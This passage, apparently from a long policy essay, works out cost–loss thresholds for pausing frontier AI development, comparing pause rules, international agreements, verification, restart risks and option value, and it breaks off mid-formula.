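Safety research can also take over the compute that capability research was using. Its share of compute then rises from 5 to 55 percent, but because of diminishing returns it progresses only 2.16 times as fast. A year of this adds 2.23 to S, which multiplies every later hazard by 0.11. The hazard ahead falls from 1.386 to 0.149, and waiting adds 0.011. The total of 0.160 gives a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The pause has removed 60 of the original 75 percentage points of risk, so e is 0.8.

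In a less favorable scenario, half of the safety knowledge becomes useless as models grow more capable, although stronger models also make safety research up to three times as productive. The same pause then cuts the risk from 75 to about 30 percent, so e is 0.6. Starting the pause 9.2 months into takeoff would lower the risk to 27 percent, because more of what researchers learned would still apply to the final models.

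Gan describes the magnitudes in the scenario as "judgments, not estimates". The 40 percent figure is an input, and the more favorable results follow partly from assuming that a year of delay does a lot of good. A 12-month pause with extra safety research has an e of 0.28 if safety research is a quarter as productive as he assumes, and 0.87 if it is one and a half times as productive. Two people who disagree only about this productivity could therefore have thresholds that differ threefold.

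The protected share also depends on q. Suppose q were 10 percent instead of 75, with every hazard scaled down by the same factor. The pause that cut the risk from 75 to 15 percent would then cut it from 10 to 1.2 percent, raising e from 0.80 to 0.88. When q is high, averting one catastrophe often leaves people exposed to the next, so the same proportional reduction in hazard prevents a smaller share of the loss. A lower q still raises the threshold, but by slightly less than it would if e stayed at 0.80.

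### When slowing down raises the risk

If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and slowing down can make catastrophe more likely. In Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute stretches takeoff from 18 to 30 months. Without useful safety research, this raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer. Requiring researchers to use AI models that are 21 months old raises it to about 92 percent, because most of the delay comes late in takeoff, when the models in use are most dangerous. Both rules would then have a negative e, so no credence in takeoff, however high, could justify them.

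A 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. The risk falls because chips accumulate during the pause, so the laboratory then spends less time at each later level of capability. If the pause starts more than 12.8 months into takeoff, this benefit is too small to offset the risk of running an already dangerous model for a year.

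The benefit of moving quickly depends on the doubtful assumption that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. A laboratory that trains several new models in a month has less time to test each one, and governments have less time to react. If hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, a pause that leads to a rush could increase the risk.

Complete failure of safety research is an extreme case, and limits on research compute are worthwhile even if safety research has only modest success. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, these limits lower the risk by 15 percentage points. Requiring older models for AI research is worthwhile only if safety research is much more successful, and it still raises the risk if safety research is half as productive as assumed.

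### Four ways to pace American laboratories

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the US government to pace its frontier companies. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The second sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The third lets companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth caps the existential risk each company may incur, for example at 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

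In the group's example, the risk cap cuts the risk from 75 to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China, which gives an e of 0.47.

Gan compares versions of these rules under ten sets of assumptions, mostly about how well safety research works. He adjusts each rule so that it delays progress by about a year at most. Dividing the fall in risk by the original 75 percent gives these values of e:

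| Rule | Main scenario | Range over the ten sets |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.95 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 0.73 | 0.28 to 0.90 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.22 |
| Risk cap | 0.14 | −0.33 to 0.98 |
| Older models for AI research | 0.09 | −0.16 to 0.48 |

What a laboratory does during a pause matters more than almost anything else in the table. Giving all the compute to customers lowers the cost to them a little, but the pause then prevents less than a quarter as much of the loss as one that funds safety research. The AI Futures Project regards the customers-only pause as a stopgap and warns that companies could use the time to generate training data for later, and that their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

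Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the group would make companies publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would then pay for the work and share the benefits with its competitors.

The risk cap has the widest range because Gan's laboratory meets it by slowing down. If safety research is weak, the slowdown lasts so long that small monthly risks add up to more than the risk of a fast takeoff. Real companies could also meet a cap by using safer designs or better monitoring, which is why the AI Futures Project prefers a cap in the long run. A cap would work only if the assessors judged the risk accurately, and companies would press them to judge it low.

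The group's 0.47 and Gan's higher figures for other rules can't be used to confirm each other, because Gan used the group's 40 percent to set the productivity of safety research. His comparison is better evidence of which rules depend most on that productivity than of how much protection any of them would provide.

### Countries outside the pause

Those values of e leave out the effect of developers that don't pause. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company or country that pauses alone may leave the world no safer. A country with a long enough lead can still gain something by pausing for no longer than that lead lasts.

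*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country to Gan's model, one that starts six months behind the leader and whose safety research is half as productive. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if the first to complete its takeoff can then remove the danger from the other country's AI, and 99 percent if the other country's takeoff continues. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under each policy, with e in brackets.

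| Policy | Winner removes the other's danger | Other country's takeoff continues |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for a year, compute to customers | 71% (0.11) | 96% (0.03) |
| Leader pauses for a year, with safety research | 29% (0.64) | 94% (0.05) |
| Leader limits research to 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 41% (0.49) | 86% (0.13) |
| Leader adopts a risk cap | 97% (−0.21) | 99% (0) |
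| Both pause for two years, with safety research | 7% (0.92) | 79% (0.20) |

The leader's one-year pause has an e of 0.64 in one column and 0.05 in the other. If C/L is 5 percent, the threshold is about 8 percent for the first column and about 100 percent for the second. Advocates of a unilateral pause therefore need to explain what the leader would do about its rival's AI after finishing first. Gan mentions a "defensive intervention" but does not model one.

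A risk cap does badly here because it slows the leader most near the end, so the rival can catch up when both countries' models are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late in takeoff, when more capable AI can help with safety work. It would relax the cap if China accelerated, but Gan's version has no such adjustment. Without one, late slowing is a better policy for countries acting together than for one acting alone.

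Sharing safety research can make a unilateral pause much more useful. If the rival continues its takeoff but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, a one-year pause by the leader lowers the chance of catastrophe from 94 percent (the figure if both race) to 47 percent, so e rises from 0.05 to 0.50. Better security would allow a longer pause. Halving the rate at which the rival absorbs the leader's advances would let the leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12 without losing its lead. In the more favorable column, this lowers the risk with a pause from 29 to 18 percent.

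### Better algorithms and hidden work

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a worldwide halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

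Under the MIRI proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and supervise those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. The coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. It would first sanction countries that refused to cooperate and could then take stronger measures to disrupt their projects.

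A limit on computing power would gradually lose its effect if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² calculations could match one that uses 10²⁴ today. Finke (2026) likewise notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute does not stop progress, because data and algorithms keep improving. The MIRI proposal would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable.

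Enforcing that ban would be difficult. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developing about half of them took less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden group would still need more chips to find out which ideas were useful, and that would make the group easier to detect.

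Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, auditors stationed inside companies and AI systems that check code for forbidden research. Some are not ready to use. He guesses informally that making the research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level.

Even 10 percent of the usual research effort could matter over a long halt. If progress were proportional to effort, five years at that level would reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.7, compared with 243 without a ban. The remaining effort would count for more if the first researchers achieved much more than later ones. For example, if progress were proportional to the square root of effort, the factor would be 5.7.

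Those calculations assume that people do the research. AIs that do research would be much easier to copy and hide than people, which is a particular problem for a pause triggered by evidence of takeoff. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate much of AI research, and they say that a later halt would have to restrict the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. A halt that starts after takeoff has begun is late in this sense, so governments would have to either restrict the use of existing models, which raises C, or accept a lower e.

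MIRI's researchers give no estimate of e. They thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it in 2025, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. A pause now would have to deal with more capable models and more chips than one in 2025.

Countries must also be willing to keep paying for verification. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country less than it gains from cooperating. As chips accumulate, a secret project could catch up sooner, so inspectors must find it sooner. In the paper's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Committing both countries to equally effective safety research extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the price of monitoring extends it to at least 31.8 months. Doubling the price rules out an agreement from the start. The values for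 national gains and the price of monitoring are invented, so the direction of these effects is more informative than the exact durations.

Deterring a country from cheating is also easier than stopping one that cheats. At the start of the example, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret project in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But a country that cheated anyway, perhaps because its leaders valued winning more than the model assumes, would succeed about two times in three.

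The e of an agreement should therefore account for the chance that somebody breaks it. Suppose a pause would prevent 90 percent of the loss if everyone complied and 10 percent if someone cheated, and the chance of cheating is one in four. Its e would be 0.7. Better inspections that reduced the chance of cheating to one in ten would raise e to 0.82.

### Restarting after a pause

Chips keep accumulating during a pause in research, so a laboratory could develop new models faster afterwards than it would have without the pause. Gan assumes no such speed-up in the version of the pause that cut the risk to 15 percent. In another version, the laboratory pauses six weeks later than in the first and then returns to using half of its compute for capability research. These changes raise the risk to 20 percent and lower e from 0.80 to 0.73.

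A long international pause could lead to a much faster restart. The AI Futures Project calls the unused compute "dry tinder" that could fuel a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolved. If compute kept doubling every six months for five years, laboratories would have about 1,000 times as much as at the start. Even if research speed rose only with the square root of compute, they could work about 32 times as fast, before counting any help from better models. A five-year pause that ended this way might protect less than a one-year pause with a slow restart.

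Existing treaties offer little guidance on how to end a pause. Finke reviewed eight agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expected no extension could spend the pause preparing to race. Finke instead recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, to give members time to respond if an outsider started building one.

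Finke would also raise the limit on training compute gradually instead of removing it all at once. This would reduce the danger of a sudden restart, but only if the limit also covered research experiments. Otherwise a laboratory with 1,000 times as much compute could keep each training run small and use the rest to search for better algorithms.

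## Which estimates give a low or a high threshold

For a pause that protects only in part, the action threshold is

p* = C/(e × q × V).

If takeoff has begun, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by e × q, measured in percentage points. For example, a pause that lowers the chance from 75 to 40 percent reduces it by 35 points. If C is also written as a percentage of V, the threshold is C divided by this reduction.

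### Lives of people now alive

The high estimate of C for a one-year pause is 62 million deaths, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. The middle estimate is a tenth of that, and the low estimate is a hundredth. The first row of the table uses the AI Futures Project's example of cutting the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The second row keeps the same e but uses a much lower q, and the third combines a sceptic's q with a weaker pause.

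| q | e | Points removed | p* if C = 0.75% | p* if C = 0.075% | p* if C = 0.0075% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.47 | 35 | 0.75/35 = 2.1% | 0.21% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 4.7 | 0.75/4.7 = 16% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75/0.6 = 125%, so never | 12.5% | 1.25% |

"Never" means that no credence would justify the pause.

These figures assume that a pause costs the same with and without takeoff. If it instead costs 0.075 percent in a false alarm and 0.75 percent in a takeoff, the threshold in the second row becomes 0.075/(0.075 + 4.67 − 0.75), or 1.9 percent, close to the 1.6 percent in the middle column. The cost of a false alarm therefore matters much more than the cost of pausing a real takeoff, as long as the pause prevents a large loss. With the same costs, pausing is never worthwhile in the third row, because in a takeoff it would save 0.6 percent of lives and cost 0.75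 percent.

Counting years of life instead of lives can move the threshold either way. With Bostrom's assumptions, a one-year pause gives up 34 of the 1,400 years that the average person would have after a good takeoff, or 2.4 percent, and the thresholds in the first two rows rise to 6.9 and 52 percent. Someone who expects only ordinary medical progress would get lower thresholds, because most people who die in a given year are old. If each of them would have gained 10 more years, and the average victim of a catastrophe would have had 40, the thresholds fall to about 0.5 and 4 percent.

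### The same calculation in money

At $10 million per life, a 0.75 percent risk of death costs the average American $75,000. Losing 10 percent of a year's output, the high estimate, adds $8,500, so the pause costs $83,500 per person. Removing 35 percentage points of risk is worth $3.5 million, which gives a threshold of 2.4 percent. The threshold rises to 18 percent if the pause removes 4.7 points.

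These results are close to the ones measured in lives because the price of a life enters both the cost and the loss. Across Jones's range of $5 million to $15 million per life, the first threshold falls only from 2.6 to 2.3 percent. The price matters much more if C includes only lost output and not delayed medicine. The thresholds would then be 0.24 and 1.8 percent at $10 million per life, and twice as high at $5 million.

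The price per life is a better guide here than Jones's optimal spending. His baseline policy of spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years costs about $134,000 per American. It reduces risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at his own price per life. The model appears to compare the safety gained from ten years of spending with the consumption lost in one year.

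### Counting future generations

The next table adds impersonal valuation, with V set at 10¹⁶ lives and C still at 62 million deaths. In the last column, the pause itself has a 0.1 percent chance (s) of causing a comparable catastrophe, so the threshold is roughly s divided by the percentage points of risk that the pause removes.

| Points removed | Lives now alive | Money | 10¹⁶ lives, safe pause | 10¹⁶ lives, s = 0.1% |
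|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2 in 100 million | 0.3% |
| 4.7 | 16% | 18% | 13 in 100 million | 2.1% |
| 0.6 | never | never | 1 in a million | 17% |

Someone who cares about future generations can still reject such a large V. Harris, in *Summary*, presents the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that if existential risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so, because a civilization that survives this century's dangers may be destroyed by the next century's. For example, if the risk stayed at 20 percent per century, civilization would last about five centuries on average. With 10 billion lives in each century, V would be 50 billion lives, and the threshold in the second row would be 2.7 percent. A V of 10¹⁶ lives therefore requires the risk to eventually become very small and stay that way.

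### From three months to five years

A longer pause gives more protection but loses more lives. The table below applies Gan's equations to pauses at the start of takeoff, with safety research keeping its usual 5 percent of compute. The equations take as an input a one-year e of 0.47 for a q of 75 percent. C is set at the high estimate, 0.75 percent of lives per year of pause. The columns headed "to extend" give the credence needed to prefer each pause to the next shorter one.

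| Length | e if q = 75% | p* if q = 75% | To extend, q = 75% | p* if q = 10% | To extend, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.12 | 2.1% | – | 9% | – |
| 6 months | 0.24 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 10% | 11% |
| 1 year | 0.47 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 12% | 16% |
| 2 years | 0.76 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 18% | 33% |
| 3 years | 0.89 | 3.4% | 7.8% | 24% | 90% |
| 5 years | 0.95 | 5.2% | 30% | 39% | never |

When all the hazards are smaller, e rises to 0.62, so the one-year threshold for a q of 10 percent is 12 percent instead of 16.

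Someone with a credence of 20 percent should choose a three-year pause if q is 75 percent and a one-year pause if q is 10 percent. If q is 75 percent, a five-year pause would also be better than no pause, but its last two years would cost more than they saved. With the middle estimate of C, every threshold in the table is a tenth as high, and the same person should choose five years if q is 75 percent and three if q is 10 percent.

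The table probably overstates the benefit of long pauses. In the equations, each month of safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining danger, but researchers would presumably solve the easier problems first. The equations also leave out rivals, so the rows beyond one year apply only to a pause that other countries join. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide years, and potentially decades, of extra time.

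*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under a plan that allows about ten years for safety work, and at 75 percent if there is almost no dedicated effort. At the high estimate of C, a ten-year delay means losing 7.5 percent of lives and lowers the risk by 68 percentage points, so the threshold is 11 percent. The plans also differ in political support, so the extra time accounts for only part of the 68 points.

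A very short pause can fail completely for someone who sets a ceiling on monthly risk. Gan shows that a successful pause must begin before the risk exceeds the ceiling, last long enough to make later development safe, and end before a rival catches up. If the monthly risk would later reach twice the ceiling, safety research has to halve it, which takes about eight months at the productivity assumed in the table. A country with a six-month lead could not meet all three conditions by pausing alone unless it moved more compute into safety research.

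### Which input matters most

Doubling C has the same effect on the threshold as halving any one of e, q or V. The inputs differ only in how widely people's estimates of them vary. The next table starts from a middle case with a threshold of 1.6 percent, where C is 0.075 percent, q is 10 percent and e is 0.47. Each row changes one input.

| Input | Range | Threshold | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
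| V | 10¹⁶ lives to people now alive | 1 in 75 million to 1.6% | 1.2 million |
| C | 0.0075% to 0.75% | 0.16% to 16% | 100 |
| q | 75% to 2% | 0.21% to 8% | 37 |
| e | 0.64 to 0.05 | 1.2% to 15% | 13 |
| Length of pause | 3 months to 5 years | 0.9% to 3.9% | 4 |
| Price of a life | $15 million to $5 million | 1.7% to 2.0% | 1.1 |

The range for e covers a single policy, a one-year pause by the leading country with extra safety research. The range depends on whether the country that finishes first can remove the danger from its rival's AI.

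Whether to count future generations seems to matter far more than anything else only because this table assumes a perfectly safe pause. A 0.1 percent chance that the pause causes a catastrophe adds 0.1 percent of V to the cost of the pause. This raises the threshold to 2.1 percent when V is 10¹⁶ lives and to about 3.8 percent when V counts only people now alive. The thresholds under the two ethical views then differ by less than a factor of two, and people who hold either view should worry more about how safe the pause is.

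Among the factual inputs, C has the widest range, mainly because nobody knows how many deaths a year of frontier progress would eventually prevent. Debates about pausing concentrate on q, the chance of doom, but two people who agree on q can have thresholds that differ by a factor of 100 if one of them thinks AI is about to cure most diseases.

### What each threshold requires people to believe

A threshold below 1 percent implies that, if takeoff has begun, the benefit of a pause is more than 100 times its cost. With the middle estimate of C, the pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than 7.5 percentage points, for example from 20 to 12 percent. With the high estimate, it would have to reduce the risk by more than 75 points. Anyone who thinks that each year of delay postpones the end of nearly all death would therefore find it hard to justify a threshold below 1 percent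 unless they also give weight to future generations.

The threshold is near 10 percent when a pause would save about ten times its cost. One person might reach it by believing that a pause loses 0.75 percent of lives and reduces the risk by 7.5 percentage points. Another might believe that a pause loses a tenth as many lives and reduces the risk from 2 percent to 1.25 percent. Both would use the same threshold, though they would disagree about most other questions in AI policy.

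A threshold above 50 percent means that the pause saves less than twice its cost. With the high estimate of C, the pause would have to remove less than 1.5 percentage points of risk, because either q is very small or the pause would leak badly. People who demand that takeoff be more likely than not before anyone pauses must believe one of these things, or that C is even higher. With the middle estimate of C, they would have to think that a year's pause removes less than 0.15 points.

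### Uncertain inputs

Few people would defend a single value of C, q or e. When all three are uncertain, the correct threshold is the average cost of pausing divided by the average loss that pausing prevents. Averaging the thresholds themselves is wrong, just as it is when only e is uncertain.

Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In the first, AI is dangerous and its medical benefits are modest, so the pause sacrifices 0.075 percent of lives and removes 35 points of risk. The threshold is the ratio of these, 0.2 percent. In the second, AI is fairly safe and very beneficial, so the pause sacrifices 0.75 percent of lives and removes 0.6 points of risk, a ratio of 125 percent. On average, the pause sacrifices 0.41 percent of lives and removes 17.8 points of risk, so the correct threshold is 2.3 percent. Averaging the two ratios would wrongly give 63 percent.

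For someone with a credence of 10 percent, pausing loses 0.41 percent of lives on average and saves a tenth of 17.8 percent, or 1.78 percent. If they waited for a credence of 63 percent, they would turn down a precaution expected to save more than four times as many lives as it loses. Averaging the thresholds is misleading because it gives the second scenario's 125 percent as much weight as the first scenario's 0.2 percent, although a mistaken pause in the second loses less than 1 percent of lives and a missed takeoff in the first loses 35 percent.

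Averaging e and q separately is also wrong if they are related. A year of safety research may achieve least in the worlds where alignment is hardest. If q is 75 percent and e is 0.1 in one of two equally likely scenarios, and q is 5 percent and e is 0.8 in the other, the pause removes 7.5 points in the first and 4 in the second, an average of 5.75. Multiplying the average q by the average e gives 18 points and a threshold less than a third of the correct one.

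Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that the spread of risk estimates matters at least as much as the central figure. In most models, AI catastrophe requires several steps all to happen, so very low risks come up more often than very high ones, and Bates concludes that "We probably live in a low-risk world!" Even so, the expected loss can be large. Suppose catastrophe needs three independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 percent. The overall risk is then below 1 percent in half of the possible cases, but its average is 12.5 percent, and the average determines the threshold.

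Jones's simulations have a related limitation. His result of 8.1 percent of output is the average of what people would spend if they knew the true inputs. People who don't know them should choose the single level of spending that does best on average across all the possible inputs, which may not be 8.1 percent.

Averaging is harder to defend when the uncertainty is about ethics. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to the view that V is 10¹⁶ lives has an average V of about 10¹⁴, so this one view almost entirely determines the answer. Some philosophers would deny that values from different ethical theories can be added this way. A decision maker who agrees with them can report one threshold for each view.

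### A check against Binder's model

Bostrom describes a simpler model by Binder (2021), which asks when to deploy a superintelligent system that might be unsafe. Waiting makes the system safer, but some other disaster might destroy civilization first. Let λ be the yearly chance of such a disaster and x the chance that deployment ends in catastrophe. If x falls at a continuous rate r, the chance of a good outcome is highest when people deploy as soon as x has fallen to

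x* = λ/(λ + r).

The balance is the same as in Bostrom's formula for the best delay, except that other disasters replace ordinary deaths. If the risk of other disasters (λ) is 0.1 percent a year and the risk from deploying AI (x) falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to deploy is when x reaches about 1 percent.

Binder's model takes the dangerous system as given, so it doesn't include a credence. If the danger is real with probability p, waiting is worthwhile when p × x is greater than x*. The threshold for p is therefore x*/q, where q is the risk at the start. Setting λ to 0.75 percent, the share of people who die each year, allows a comparison with the calculation in lives. An e of 0.47 over one year gives an r of about 0.63, so x* is 1.2 percent. The threshold is then 1.6 percent if q is 75 percent and 12 percent if q is 10 percent.

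The cost–loss rule gave 2.1 and 16 percent. Its thresholds are higher than those from Binder's rule because they apply to a full year's pause. Binder's rule applies to the first moment of a pause, when the risk is highest and safety research reduces it the most. A person whose credence falls between Binder's threshold and the cost–loss threshold should pause for less than a year.

The formula also comes close to Bostrom's more detailed results. With his death rate of 2.5 percent a year, x* is 19 percent if safety improves by 10 percent a year, 3.5 percent if it improves by 50 percent, and 1.1 percent if it improves by 90 percent. In Bostrom's version with risk aversion, discounting and a better life after takeoff, the corresponding risks at which to launch are about 21, 4 and 1.3 percent, when the initial risk is high enough to make waiting worthwhile.

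The two approaches differ most over permanent pauses. In Binder's model, waiting forever is never the best choice if λ stays above some fixed level, because other disasters would eventually destroy civilization and even a very risky deployment offers some chance of avoiding that. Under the cost–loss rule, a permanent pause can be the best choice, but only if C includes everything people would lose by never having the technology.

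## The value of waiting for clearer evidence

The thresholds so far assume a choice between pausing now and not pausing at all. A government could instead let development continue until the next audit and decide then. Better evidence might save it from an unnecessary pause, but a real takeoff might be impossible to halt by the time the evidence arrived. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, first for land development and later for business investment.

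### Quasi-option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Suppose a government can either preserve a tract of wild land or develop it. Development is permanent, and the government will learn next year how valuable the wilderness is. It can use that knowledge to choose next year only if it preserves the land now. The extra value preservation has because it keeps this choice open is called quasi-option value.

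Fisher (1997) formally defines quasi-option value in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Let B₀ be next year's benefit from keeping the land wild and B₁ next year's benefit from developing it. A government that learns both values before choosing can expect E[max(B₀, B₁)], the average of whichever benefit turns out higher. If it preserves the land this year but fixes next year's choice today, it can expect only max(E[B₀], E[B₁]), the higher of the two averages. The quasi-option value is the first quantity minus the second.

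For example, suppose development would be worth 5, and the wilderness is equally likely to be worth 0 or 12. A government that had to choose today would keep the land wild, for an average benefit of 6. If it learned the true value first, it would get either 5 or 12, an average of 8.5. The quasi-option value is the difference, 2.5. This value can't be negative, because the government can ignore what it learns, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher credits Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) with interpreting it as the value of information to someone who has kept the choice open.

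Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a related idea to companies in their theory of "real options". They compare the opportunity to invest to a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy something later at a set price. In one example, a factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will either fall to 100 or rise to 300, with equal chances, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth 600 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773, so the investor should wait even though building now is profitable. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) makes the general point that the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" leaves out the value of waiting.

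Dixit and Pindyck's option value for the factory is 173, the difference between the value of waiting to learn the price (773) and the value of building now (600). *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) puts the quasi-option value at 227. This measure compares 773 with 545, the value of committing today to build next year whatever the price. Learning the price is therefore worth 227, but the year's delay costs 55, leaving a net gain of about 173. Fisher argued in 1997 that the two measures were equivalent. Mensink and Requate found an error in his argument in 2005, and Fisher conceded that the measures are equal only in special cases.

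*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes the quasi-option value as the value of learning and Dixit and Pindyck's option value as a net value. The difference matters for a pause because better evidence about takeoff almost always has some value, but waiting for it is worthwhile only if that value exceeds the harm from the delay.

### Irreversible on both sides

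Environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. An ecosystem may never recover from pollution, which favors acting early. But a power company that installs expensive filters can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which favors waiting.

Waiting for more evidence before pausing AI means letting development continue. In Arrow and Fisher's example, this is closer to building on the land than to preserving it. On this view, pausing preserves the option to choose later, because a government can lift a pause as soon as the evidence weakens, but no later decision can undo a takeoff that has escaped human control.

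But some losses from a pause remain after it is lifted, such as deaths from delayed medicine or a lost lead over rivals. Continuing development also preserves an option, because the government can pause later as long as takeoff can still be halted. Deciding whether to pause therefore requires numerical estimates as well as knowing which losses are irreversible.

### A two-period example

Let C = 1, L = 40, e = 0.5 and p = 10 percent. If C is the middle estimate of 8.5 percent of a year's world output, L is 3.4 years of output, which corresponds to a chance of catastrophe, q, of about 3.4 percent. Since p is above the simple threshold, C/(eL), of 5 percent, a government that had to choose between pausing now and never should pause now.

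Now suppose a new audit will be available later. It will raise an alarm 80 percent of the time if takeoff has begun and 10 percent of the time if it has not. Assume for now that a pause would work just as well after the audit.

| Policy | Expense if takeoff has begun | Expense if it has not | Expected expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 40 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Pause now | 1 + 20 = 21 | 1 | 3.0 |
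| Wait, and pause on an alarm | 0.8 × 21 + 0.2 × 40 = 24.8 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 2.57 |

An alarm would raise the credence from 10 to 47 percent, and a clean audit would lower it to 2.4 percent. These are on opposite sides of the 5 percent threshold, so the decision to pause would depend on the audit's result. Waiting for it saves 0.43 compared with pausing now.

Let x be the chance that a real takeoff can no longer be halted by the time the audit arrives. In that case, the government pays for a pause that prevents nothing. This possibility adds 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 × x, or 1.6x, to the expected cost of waiting. Waiting is better than pausing now only if 2.57 + 1.6x is less than 3, so x must be below about 27 percent. At that threshold, the audit's value to a government that waits equals the cost of the delay, 0.54.

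In general, with h as the hit rate, waiting is better when

C × (chance of no alarm) > p × eL × (1 − h + hx).

In the example, the inequality is 0.83 > 2 × (0.2 + 0.8x). The left side is the expected saving from not pausing when there is no alarm. The right side is the expected loss from alarms that never come or come too late.

The same formula gives the credence above which a government should pause now instead of waiting for the audit.

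| Chance that takeoff can't be halted after the wait | Credence needed to pause now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 27% | 10% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 83% or more | 5% |

Being able to wait safely for a good audit therefore raises the threshold from 5 to 19 percent. Above 19 percent, the government should pause immediately even if waiting is perfectly safe, because the audit misses one takeoff in five.

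How long a government can wait depends on how quickly takeoffs become impossible to halt. If 5 percent of those still possible to halt are lost each month, x, the total share lost during the wait, reaches 27 percent after about six months. If 10 percent are lost each month, it takes about three. Nobody has measured this rate, and people may disagree about whether to wait for the next report because they assume different rates.

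Missed takeoffs also lower the limit on x much more than false alarms do. Doubling the audit's false-alarm rate to 20 percent lowers the limit from 27 to 21 percent, while doubling the miss rate to 40 percent lowers it to 4 percent. Even a perfect audit wouldn't justify waiting if x were above 45 percent.

One reason to pause later is that safety research may become more productive as models advance, as in Gan's less favorable scenario. If waiting raised e from 0.5 to 0.6 for takeoffs that could still be halted, the limit on x would rise to 39 percent.

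### Pausing until the evidence arrives

A government could also pause now and continue the pause only if the audit raises an alarm. Suppose the audit takes a quarter of the planned pause, that quarter costs 0.25, and ending the pause early gives no protection. The expected expense is then 2.78, which is lower than the 3.0 for a full pause and, if x is above 13 percent, lower than the expense of waiting without a pause. A short pause followed by a review is therefore the best of the three policies over a wide range, including 27 percent, where waiting and a full pause are equally good.

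This result holds only if the audit is as informative during a pause as it would be without one. Investigators could still read company records and measure how much existing models speed up researchers. But the most direct evidence of takeoff is faster progress, and a pause stops the progress they would need to measure.

If the audit caught only 60 percent of takeoffs, a clean result would lower the credence only from 10 percent to 4.7 percent. The remaining three quarters of the pause would cost 0.75 and have a threshold of 3.75 percent, so the government should finish the pause even after a clean audit, which would make the review pointless. Anyone who proposes a short pause to gather evidence should therefore say what evidence they expect to gather.

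### Deciding now or waiting for the next forecast

*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the meteorologists' cost–loss model to cover waiting. In its example, an outdoor event is planned for Saturday. Cancelling on Thursday costs C₂, cancelling on Friday costs more, C₁, and going ahead in bad weather costs L. Friday's forecast will be more accurate than Thursday's.

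On Friday the organiser can use the simple rule and cancel if the probability of bad weather exceeds C₁/L. On Thursday the organiser should cancel if

C₂ < p′C₁ + (1 − p′)p̂L.

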